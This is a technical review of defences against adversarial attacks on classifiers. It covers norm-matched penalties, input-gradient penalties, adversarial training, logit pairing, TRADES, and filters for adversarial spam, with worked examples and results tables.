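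Suppose there are 10,000 independent features with variance 1, the true coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no noise, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The true rule makes no errors on clean inputs, but its coefficients add up to 9.8, so the attacker can shift every prediction by 0.98, for a squared error of 0.96. With the matching penalty, $0.01\lVert w\rVert_1^2$, the best rule uses only 32 features. Its squared error is 0.06 on clean inputs and 0.28 under attack. The penalty removes the many small coefficients, which add little to the predictions but together let the attacker shift them a lot.

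An $\ell_2$ penalty shrinks all these coefficients by the same proportion, and no amount of such shrinking brings the squared error under attack below 0.96. The choice of norm therefore matters a great deal in this example.

The guarantee's factor of 1.8 still allows for a better model. The theorem also assumes that the defender knows the true coefficients and how the features vary together, so it does not cover errors in estimating them from a finite sample.

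### Scarce data and strong attacks

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers trained on a finite sample with the worst-case logistic loss, which already contains the dual norm of the weights. The defender also adds a separate penalty outside the loss, and they asked whether this penalty should use the dual norm too.

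They assumed Gaussian features and labels that follow a true linear rule, and let the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. In this limit, the random differences between training sets average out, and a small set of equations gives the exact error rates. They also compared the theory with simulations that used 1,000 features.

The analysis splits the robust error into two parts:

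$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the attacker changes them. Without label noise, the clean error is the angle between the learned and the true weights, divided by 180 degrees. The boundary error depends on this angle and on $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_* / \lVert w\rVert_2$, which is how far the attacker can push the score relative to how much the score normally varies.

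For a classifier with 100 features and no clean errors, facing an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.05, equal weights give a ratio of 0.5 and a boundary error of 38%. If the classifier needs only one feature, the ratio falls to 0.05 and the boundary error to 4%. An $\ell_1$ penalty moves the weights towards the one-feature case, but raises the clean error if the true rule uses many features.

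Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, tuning the strength of each for the best result. The $\ell_1$ penalty beat the $\ell_2$ penalty when examples were scarce relative to features and the attack budget was large. In other cases, the $\ell_2$ penalty did as well or better. With no attack, they expect $\ell_2$ to be better for Gaussian data.

Penalties of the form $\sum_j |w_j|^r$ include the usual squared $\ell_2$ penalty ($r = 2$) and the $\ell_1$ penalty ($r = 1$). With one training example per feature, the best $r$ moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack grew stronger. Against a moderate attack, a penalty between the two was best.

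Part of the $\ell_1$ penalty's advantage appears where the classifier is of little use. As the number of examples per feature approaches zero, the clean error approaches 50% under every penalty, which is no better than guessing. In this limit, the boundary error disappears under the $\ell_1$ penalty, but under the others the attacker can still turn some correct predictions into wrong ones.

A bound in the same work helps explain why scarcity matters. It limits how much higher the robust error can be on new data than on the training data. One part of the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ and to the largest dual norm that the penalty allows, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Weights with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt{d}$ when spread evenly over all $d$ features. With 10,000 features, this part is therefore 100 times larger when the $\ell_2$ norm is limited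 to 1 than when the $\ell_1$ norm is. The comparison favours $\ell_1$ only if some rule with a small $\ell_1$ norm also classifies well.

The rule also held when some features were harder to attack than others. In one test, squared changes to half of the features counted 2.5 times as heavily towards the attacker's budget. The matching penalty was 2.5 times as heavy on the squared weights of the other half, which were easier to attack. It gave a lower robust error than an even $\ell_2$ penalty, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

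These results fit with the regression example, where the norm mattered a great deal even with unlimited data because the penalty was the only protection. In adversarial training, the loss already contains the dual norm, so an extra penalty adds little when there is enough data. Demontis and colleagues trained their spam classifiers without an adversarial loss and with only 2.5 training examples per feature, and both conditions favour a matched penalty.

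### The optimiser as a hidden penalty

A defender may get the effect of a matched penalty without adding one. Faghri and colleagues built on earlier proofs about optimisers to show that, on linearly separable data, the choice of optimiser alone can lead training to the classifier that best resists a given attack.

These optimisers are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size in a chosen norm. If the norm is $\ell_1$, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent. If it is $\ell_\infty$, a step's size is the largest change to any single weight, so the best step changes every weight by the same amount. Over many steps, the weights approach the direction with the largest margins relative to the chosen norm. This is why coordinate descent produces a classifier that resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while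 changing all weights equally produces one that resists $\ell_1$ attacks.

Faghri and colleagues compared matched and unmatched methods on artificial separable data with more features than examples. For each of the three usual attack norms, the optimiser and the explicit penalty matched to that norm found the most robust classifier. The gap between matched and unmatched methods grew with the ratio of features to examples, so here too matching mattered more when data were scarce.

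The explicit penalty needed only a very small coefficient. As the coefficient approaches zero, the direction of the solution approaches that of the most robust classifier. Adversarial training finds that classifier only if the defender sets $\epsilon$ to the largest budget the classifier can withstand, and finding that budget may take several training runs. But these guarantees concern attacks on the training examples, so they do not show how the classifier performs on new inputs, with or without an attack.

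Common training methods also depart from the theory. Most practitioners compute each step from a small random batch of examples. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves that, with such batches, adding momentum, which averages recent steps, brings the margin only approximately to its maximum. It also cites an earlier result that Adam, a widely used optimiser, has the same bias on linear logistic regression as a method that uses only the signs of the gradient. That bias suits a defender who expects an $\ell_1$ attack, but defending against the $\ell_\infty$ attacks common in image research would require changing the optimiser or adding a penalty.

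A model's architecture can also change which attack the training protects against. A two-layer linear convolutional network still computes a weighted sum of the inputs, but gradient descent adjusts the layers separately. Faghri and colleagues show that the trained network is most robust to attacks that are limited at each spatial frequency in the image, whereas gradient descent on a single layer of weights protects against $\ell_2$ attacks.

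### Beyond linear models

A nonlinear classifier has no single set of weights for the attacker to exploit. Near a given input $x$, however, its score $f$ is roughly linear:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

In a nonlinear classifier, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ takes the place of the weights, and a small attack can change the score by about $\epsilon\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_*$. Matching the penalty to the attack then means penalising the dual norm of the gradient at each training example. Yadav and colleagues derived such a penalty for kernel classifiers, which uses the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It made kernel logistic regression more robust, but on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the resulting classifier had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models they compared.

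The usual kernel penalty, which limits the size of the whole function, had little effect on robustness until it was strong enough to reduce clean accuracy. Other choices, such as the type of classifier, mattered more. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel had 73.4% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 40/255 without any adversarial training, while an SVM with the same type of kernel had 16.2%.

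Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoided the approximation by letting the attacker change the features that the kernel computes instead of the inputs. For kernel regression, the worst squared error is then exactly

$$\left(|y - f(x)| + \epsilon\lVert f\rVert\right)^2$$

Expanding the square gives a term $2\epsilon\,|y - f(x)|\,\lVert f\rVert$, so the penalty grows with the errors and adapts to noisy data. Ordinary ridge regression adds a fixed multiple of $\lVert f\rVert^2$, and the best coefficient depends on how noisy the data are. With the matched penalty, a default $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives similar error guarantees even when the noise level is unknown.

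They tested the method on data about abalone, a shellfish. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of variation the model explains. A negative score means the model predicts less accurately than if it always guessed the average.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Attack on features, default $\epsilon$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
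| Attack on features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack on inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default setting improved robustness without reducing the clean fit. A larger fixed $\epsilon$ improved robustness further under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but reduced the clean fit by a third. Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes to the inputs matched that attack most closely, but barely improved on ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that training against changes to the features is easier to optimise. If so, a penalty that is easy to minimise may be more useful than one that describes the attack precisely. But the same budget has a different effect on features than on inputs, so the two kinds of training may also have differed in strength.

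The link between the optimiser and the attack is weaker for neural networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the optimiser results to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Adam again favours a large margin relative to the largest parameter. But *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out that training such networks generally leads to a point where small adjustments no longer improve the margin, which may not be the best solution overall. The norm in these results also covers the parameters of every layer. Unlike in a linear classifier, it does not determine the effect of an attack, which also depends on how the layers combine.

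Flexible models have an advantage over linear ones. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that if the form of the classifier is unrestricted, training against an attack in any norm moves the decision boundary from its most accurate position by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and by at most order $\epsilon$ in smoother problems.

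Real networks have not fully reproduced the linear results. Faghri and colleagues varied the coefficient of the TRADES penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A very small coefficient was enough to find the most robust classifier in their linear experiments, but lowering the coefficient on CIFAR-10 made the network less robust. They suspect that a large enough network, trained for long enough at the right $\epsilon$, would behave more like the linear models, but they did not test this.

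## How are such penalties built for neural networks?

Unlike linear classifiers, neural networks have no exact formula for the worst case. Many are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, note that such a network acts as a linear model with fixed weights as long as the same units stay active. Within a region of inputs where this holds, the formulas for linear classifiers apply to the network's scores. But an attack that switches even one unit on or off moves the input into a region with different weights, and there are far too many regions to check.

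Defenders therefore approximate the harm term $H$. They can estimate it from the slope of the loss at the clean input, or run the attack during training and measure the damage.

### Penalising the input gradient

Near a clean input, a network's loss is roughly linear, like its score. By this first-order formula, a small attack can raise the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, used this to turn the worst-case problem into a penalised one:

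$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\rVert_*\right]$$

Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and the FGSM step is exactly the input change that raises the loss by this amount. Suppose an input has three features, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise the loss by about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An $\ell_2$ attacker can raise it by about 0.055, and an $\ell_1$ attacker, who changes only the first feature, by about 0.05.

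In each training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of clean examples and the gradient of that loss with respect to the inputs. It multiplies the sum of the gradient's absolute values by a coefficient and adds the result to the loss. It then differentiates this total with respect to the network's weights to adjust them. This requires differentiating through the gradient calculation itself, a technique called double backpropagation that dates from 1992.

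Lyu and colleagues avoided the extra differentiation by applying the most harmful small change to each input and training on the changed inputs, which roughly doubled the training time. The $\ell_2$ version, which they preferred, slightly reduced the error on clean images of handwritten digits. But they tested robustness only with random noise, which is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who picks the worst direction.

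As in adversarial logistic regression, the penalty shrinks on examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, because the loss is almost flat around them. Lyu and colleagues consider this an advantage.

But the flatness can also make the estimate of the damage badly wrong. For example, suppose a classifier with one feature has a score of $10x$, and an input at $x = 1$ has the label +1. The loss is about 0.00005 and its slope is about 0.0005, so the formula predicts that a change of 1.5 would raise the loss to about 0.0007. But moving the input to $x = -0.5$ changes the score to −5, which makes the decision wrong and raises the loss to about 5.

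### How far gradient penalties have come

As the matching rule predicts, networks trained with the $\ell_1$ penalty tended to be more accurate in early CIFAR-10 tests than networks trained with a penalty on the squared $\ell_2$ norm. These tests used FGSM to change every colour value by two levels, but FGSM takes only one step. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested a gradient penalty from 2017 against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The network classified 95.34% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. An undefended network of the same kind had almost the same clean accuracy, 95.29%, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to change much.

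Much better results came in 2024. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer, a modern type of image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their objective was simple:

$$0.8\, L(\theta, x, y) + 1.2\, \epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\rVert_1$$

The penalty, relative to the clean loss, is 1.5 times as large as the first-order formula suggests. The evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, some of which do not use gradients.

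| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the two smaller budgets, the gradient penalty did almost as well as adversarial training, although the penalised network never trained on an attacked image. The gap widened at 4/255, as expected of an estimate based on the slope at the clean input. The comparison may favour the penalty at the smaller budgets, because the adversarially trained network trained against attacks of 4/255 and might have done better at those budgets if it had trained against weaker attacks.

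Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the network's units. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so the gradient that the penalty measures also jumps, and gradient descent cannot reliably reduce it. They trained a ResNet-50, an older type of network, with ReLUs and the penalty, and it reached 6.8% accuracy under attack, while its clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. Replacing the ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar but smooth curve, raised these figures to 30.0% and 60.3%. The same change raised adversarial training's accuracy under attack only from 31.6% to 32.6%. They also found that the gradient penalty needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a gradual start to training, which may be another reason earlier attempts failed.

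The pattern of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, the network was trained to have gradients that follow the edges in each image, with no constraint on their size. Its accuracy under the 4/255 attack was 35.0%, compared with zero for ordinary training.

### Training on the attack

A defender who runs the attack does not need the loss to be nearly linear, because training uses the actual loss on the attacked input. The simplest version is the mixed objective of Goodfellow and colleagues:

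$$\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\left(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and did not tune it. In each training step, the program computes the input gradient for a batch, makes an FGSM copy of every example, and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over originals and copies. It treats the copies as fixed inputs because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Each step makes new copies, so training always uses attacks on the current version of the network.

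On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, this training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues had to enlarge the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer to get the full benefit. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training, and its clean error rate was 1.14%, compared with an average of 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training. The penalty therefore improved clean accuracy here, as an ordinary regulariser would.

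The gain came from the direction of the pixel changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained on images with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, so training on them rarely exposes the network to a harmful input.

The trained network remained overconfident in its wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 81.4%. The 17.9% also measures resistance only to the attack used in training, and a stronger attack can still defeat such a network.

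### Matching the outputs

The mixed objective gives an image and its attacked copy the same label, but contains nothing to show that the two are nearly the same picture. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term that does. Logits are the scores a network gives to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits for an input and $x'$ is its attacked copy, logit pairing adds

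$$\lambda\, \lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert_2^2$$

to the mixed loss. In each training step, PGD creates the attacked copies, the network computes logits for both versions, and the update lowers the two classification losses and the distance between the logits together. The term is zero when the attack leaves every score unchanged, and it grows with any difference, even one that does not alter the decision.

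The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises a difference in scores relative to a wrong label. On digits, any value from about 0.2 to 1 beat adversarial training alone, and a weight of 1 raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4%. On photographs of house numbers, a weight of 0.5 raised that accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9%, but weights above 2 brought no benefit. Kannan and colleagues reported a much larger gain on ImageNet, from 3.9% to 27.9%, but the defence later failed under longer attacks.

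TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, compares probabilities instead of logits. Let $p(x)$ be the probabilities that the network gives to the classes for input $x$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ in their notation means a strong penalty.

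A TRADES step first adds a little random noise to each image. Without the noise, the attack could not start, because the divergence between a prediction and itself is zero and has zero slope. PGD then changes the image to increase the divergence. Finally, the program updates the weights to lower the clean loss plus the weighted divergence.

The clean loss is the only part that uses the correct label. The divergence compares the attacked prediction with the network's own clean prediction, so if the network mistakes a clean image of a cat for a dog, the penalty is smallest when it also classifies the attacked image as a dog. But a defender can compute the penalty on unlabelled images, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones.

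TRADES is based on splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error. Both are hard to minimise directly because an error count jumps whenever a decision changes. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth quantity and proved, for two classes, that these quantities together bound how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error.

The TRADES paper uses an artificial problem to show what the penalty's weight does at its extremes. The inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but an attacker can make it misclassify every input by pushing each one into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its decisions. TRADES leads to the first classifier when the weight is near zero and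 to the second when it is very large.

Real data give a more gradual trade. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight of the divergence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about four. Between weights of 3 and 5, clean accuracy fell by two points for each point gained in robust accuracy. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under the same attack, compared with 47.0% for the worst-case training of Mądry and colleagues.

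### Lower confidence as a shortcut

A network can reduce a matching term without becoming harder to fool. Suppose a network with two classes gives a clean image the logits (4, 0) and its attacked copy (1, 3), so the attack succeeds. If the network halves all its logits, the clean image gets (2, 0) and the copy gets (0.5, 1.5). Both decisions stay the same, so the attack still succeeds. But the squared distance between the logits falls from 18 to 4.5, and the divergence in TRADES falls from 2.00 to 0.83.

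The clean loss counteracts this because it rises when the network becomes less confident in the right answer, but in the example it rises only from 0.02 to 0.13. With a weight of 6, the TRADES objective for this image therefore falls from 12.0 to 5.1, although the decision boundary has not moved.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed that the same thing happens in logit pairing. If one factor $\gamma$ multiplies all the logits, the pairing term is proportional to $\gamma^2$, so on its own it always pushes $\gamma$ towards zero. On CIFAR-10, logit pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits, from 8.31 to 4.02. Replacing the pairing term with a plain penalty on logit size recovered slightly more than half of pairing's improvement under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding the same penalty on top of pairing made the results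 worse.

Kannan and colleagues had already seen hints of this. As a control, they paired the logits of randomly chosen clean images, most of them from different classes. Such pairs contain no information about any attack, but training on them still made the networks much more robust on digits and house numbers. Penalising the size of the logits directly worked even better on digits.

These results have two possible explanations. Smaller logits may accompany a boundary that is farther from the data, or they may only make the attack's gradients less useful. One of Summers and Dinneen's experiments suggests the second, at least for FGSM. They trained a network on clean images with label smoothing, which sets the target confidence in the correct class slightly below 100%. Smoothing by 1% raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD improved only gradually as they increased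 the smoothing. Moving the boundary farther from the data should have helped against both attacks.

### Matching relative scores

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, changed the matching term so that shrinking the logits no longer helps. They divide each list of logits by its own length before comparing the two:

$$(1 - p_y(x)) \left\lVert \frac{z(x)}{\lVert z(x)\rVert_2} - \frac{z(x')}{\lVert z(x')\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2$$

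Here $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean image. In the example above, halving the logits leaves the squared distance at 1.37. The factor in front rises from 0.02 to 0.12, because the network now gives the correct class a lower probability. The whole term therefore grows about sevenfold, whereas the ordinary logit pairing term would have fallen by three quarters. Liu and colleagues made the change for a different reason. They argue that clean and attacked images are too different for a network to give them equal scores, and that forcing it to do so lowers clean accuracy.

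Their method also changes how the weights develop. They noticed that the decision boundary can move abruptly from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, and that robust accuracy on new images declines late in training. After each epoch $n$, they therefore blend the new weights $\theta_n$ with the blended weights from the epoch before:

$$\theta'_n = \kappa_n \theta'_{n-1} + (1-\kappa_n)\,\theta_n, \qquad \kappa_n = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

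The older weights count for 18% of the blend after the first epoch, 55% after the tenth and 92% after the hundredth, so the network can change quickly at first and only slowly later. Training continues from the blended weights.

Liu and colleagues tested both changes on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives each method's results from the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD.

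| Training | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.3% | 46.3% |
| With logit pairing | 52.4% | 46.1% |
| With relative matching | 51.6% | 46.6% |
| With relative matching and blended weights | 53.7% | 48.8% |

Logit pairing improved accuracy by two points under PGD, but not under AutoAttack. Relative matching kept a gain of only 0.3 points over PGD training under AutoAttack, so its main benefit over logit pairing was five points of clean accuracy. Most of the improvement under AutoAttack came with the blended weights, which mattered more in these experiments than the exact form of the matching term. Blending also raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack from 50.4% to 53.7% on a larger network.

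### Smoothness

Gradient penalties and training on attacks both make the network's output change more slowly around the training examples. For small budgets the link is exact. By the first-order formula, an FGSM copy has a loss of about $L + \epsilon\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$. The mixed objective with equal weights is therefore roughly

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\rVert_1$$

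which is a gradient penalty at half strength. Logit pairing has a similar form. A small change $\delta$ alters the logits by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slope of each logit with respect to each feature, so the pairing term penalises the squared length of $J\delta$. TRADES pushes the boundary away from the data in the same way, by making predictions change less within the budget.

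Measurements on ImageNet support this reading. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient averaged 3,892 in an ordinary Swin transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one, although adversarial training does not explicitly penalise the gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) treats the two methods as alternatives for a different purpose, stopping small changes to an input from altering the explanation of a network's decision.

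The methods differ when the loss is a curved function of the input. A gradient penalty measures the slope only at the clean input, and the loss can be flat there but rise steeply a short distance away. PGD finds that rise if its steps lead there. FGSM measures the loss at one point far from the clean input and can miss a peak between the two.

### Computing cost and knowledge of the attack

Ordinary training needs two passes through the network for each batch, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute the gradients. Every PGD step adds two more, so training with $K$ steps takes $2K + 2$ passes, which is 8 for three steps, 22 for ten and 82 for forty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for the gradient penalty, whatever the budget. On their machines, training with the penalty took 63% as long as three-step PGD training. Kannan and colleagues' PGD training on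 ImageNet took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step from a random starting point. Training on such attacks can suddenly collapse, leaving a network that resists FGSM but has almost no accuracy under PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to attacks that always move the same distance, because the network can then lower its loss at that distance alone. Its method varies the step size at random and caps it by checking whether the gradient at the end of the last step was still aligned with the direction of the attack. This check adds almost no computation, because training already produces nearly everything it needs.

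Johnson and Rim's method uses the network's weights and active units, rather than input gradients, to find a few directions for each image in which the output is especially sensitive. It then penalises the response along them. When they removed these directions from attacks on a digit classifier, the attacks' success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.4%. Training with the penalty took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 40-step PGD training for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.2% of the image's norm, and three-step training up to 2%, but did worse on larger changes. They tested it only on handwritten digits.

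The methods also require different knowledge of the attacker. For a gradient penalty, the defender needs to know only the norm. The budget appears only as a multiplier, so in practice it merges with the coefficient, which the defender has to tune anyway. Training on attacks requires the full set of allowed changes, plus a number of steps, a step size and a starting point, but it can handle attackers that no norm describes. For example, a defender who expects someone to add keywords to PDF files can generate such files and train on them, whereas a gradient gives little information about the effect of adding a whole word. Logit pairing and TRADES require the same knowledge as other training on attacks because they also generate an attacked copy of each input.

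## What changes when the defender knows the attacker's aim and how often attacks come?

Spammers, card thieves and malware authors disguise only malicious items, and some malicious items arrive undisguised. A defender who knows this can choose which errors to guard against and set the penalty's weight according to how often attacks occur.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a filter gives every item a suspicion score. Legitimate scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The two kinds of item are equally common. The threshold with the fewest errors is 2, halfway between the means. It flags 2.3% of legitimate items and misses 2.3% of malicious ones, so the clean error is 2.3%.

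A known attack now lowers every malicious score by 2. The malicious scores then centre on the threshold, so the filter misses half of them and the error rises to 26.1%. Moving the threshold to 1 reduces the error to 15.9%. When nobody attacks, however, the new threshold has an error of 8.0%, because it flags 15.9% of legitimate items, seven times as many as before. The lower threshold biases the filter towards safety by making it more likely to call any item malicious.

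Which threshold is better depends on the share $s$ of malicious items that the attacker disguises. The expected error is $2.3\% + 23.9\% \times s$ for threshold 2 and $8.0\% + 7.9\% \times s$ for threshold 1, so threshold 1 is better only when $s$ is above about 36%.

A share $s$ corresponds to a penalty weight of $\lambda = s/(1-s)$, so choosing a weight amounts to assuming an attack rate. Each weight has its own best threshold:

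| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of malicious items disguised | Best threshold | Clean error | Error if all are disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| 0.11 | 10% | 1.84 | 2.4% | 23.4% |
| 0.56 | 36% | 1.47 | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.33 | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| No clean term | 100% | 1.00 | 8.0% | 15.9% |

At an attack rate of 36%, the threshold of 1.47 has an expected error of 9.1%, compared with 10.8% for thresholds 1 and 2. A defender who knows the attack rate can therefore do better than one who ignores the attack or prepares only for it.

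In these figures, a false alarm and a miss count as equally bad. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, or if legitimate items are twice as common, threshold 1 beats threshold 2 only when the attacker disguises more than 78% of malicious items. If a false alarm is three times as bad, threshold 1 never beats threshold 2.

### The best response to a known spammer

Dalvi and colleagues worked out the best response for naive Bayes, a filter that adds up a contribution from each word and flags an email if the total is high enough. In their simplest experiment, the spammer gains 20 units of utility for each spam email that gets through and loses 1 for each added word. The spammer therefore adds the fewest words that get an email past the filter, up to 20.

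The defender then works backwards. For each incoming email $x'$, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that this spammer would have sent as $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is the version of $x$ that the spammer sends. The filter compares this with the probability of $x'$ among legitimate emails, which the spammer does not touch, and takes the costs of the two kinds of error into account.

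The test data were 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list. When a false alarm counted ten times as much as a miss, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the attack and all 481 after it, while the best response missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the best response missed 164.

False alarms also fell from two to none when the spammer added words, so the new filter did not improve simply by flagging more email. The threshold example can show why. Suppose the attacker lowers a malicious score only as far as needed to get under the old threshold of 2, and by 2 at most. Malicious items that scored between 2 and 4 now sit just below 2, while those above 4 stay where they are because lowering them by 2 would not get them under the threshold. That leaves no malicious items between 2 and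 4. The best filter therefore flags scores just below 2, where the disguised items cluster, and scores above 4, and lets everything else through. Nearly all its errors are the 2.3% of malicious items that scored below 2 from the start, so its total error is about 1.1%, half the old filter's error on clean data.

This success depends on the attacker doing exactly what the defender predicted. The attacker's simplest response is to stop disguising anything, since a malicious item with a score of 3 now gets through unaltered. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues has the same gap. Its formula gives a spam probability of zero to any email that the old filter would have caught and that the spammer would have found worth disguising. It would therefore let through all 387 spam emails that the ordinary filter caught, if the spammer sent them unaltered. Lowering the threshold to 1 creates no such gap,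 because undisguised items score higher than disguised ones.

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a contest in which both sides kept adapting. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter learned that these words now appeared in spam. The spammer then stopped using them, which made them rare in spam and therefore useful again.

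### Allowing for doubt about the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the exact prediction of the attacker's behaviour with a probability model. In Naveiro and colleagues' *Adversarial classification* (2018), the defender is unsure what the spammer gains from a delivered email, what an edit costs, and how likely the spammer thinks detection is. The defender gives each of these a probability distribution and draws many possible spammers from them. The share of these spammers who would turn email $x$ into $x'$ is an estimate of the probability $P(x \to x')$. If both kinds of error cost the same, the filter flags $x'$ when

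$$P(\text{spam}) \sum_x P(x \to x')\,P(x \mid \text{spam}) > P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x' \mid \text{legitimate})$$

The best response of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every $P(x \to x')$ is either 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a simulated spammer who could add one word. On attacked emails, naive Bayes was 76% accurate and the new filter was 92% accurate. The new filter's accuracy stayed above 87% when the spammer's beliefs differed from those the defender had assumed, and it performed better under large differences than a filter based on an exact prediction. But allowing for more doubt than necessary reduced accuracy.

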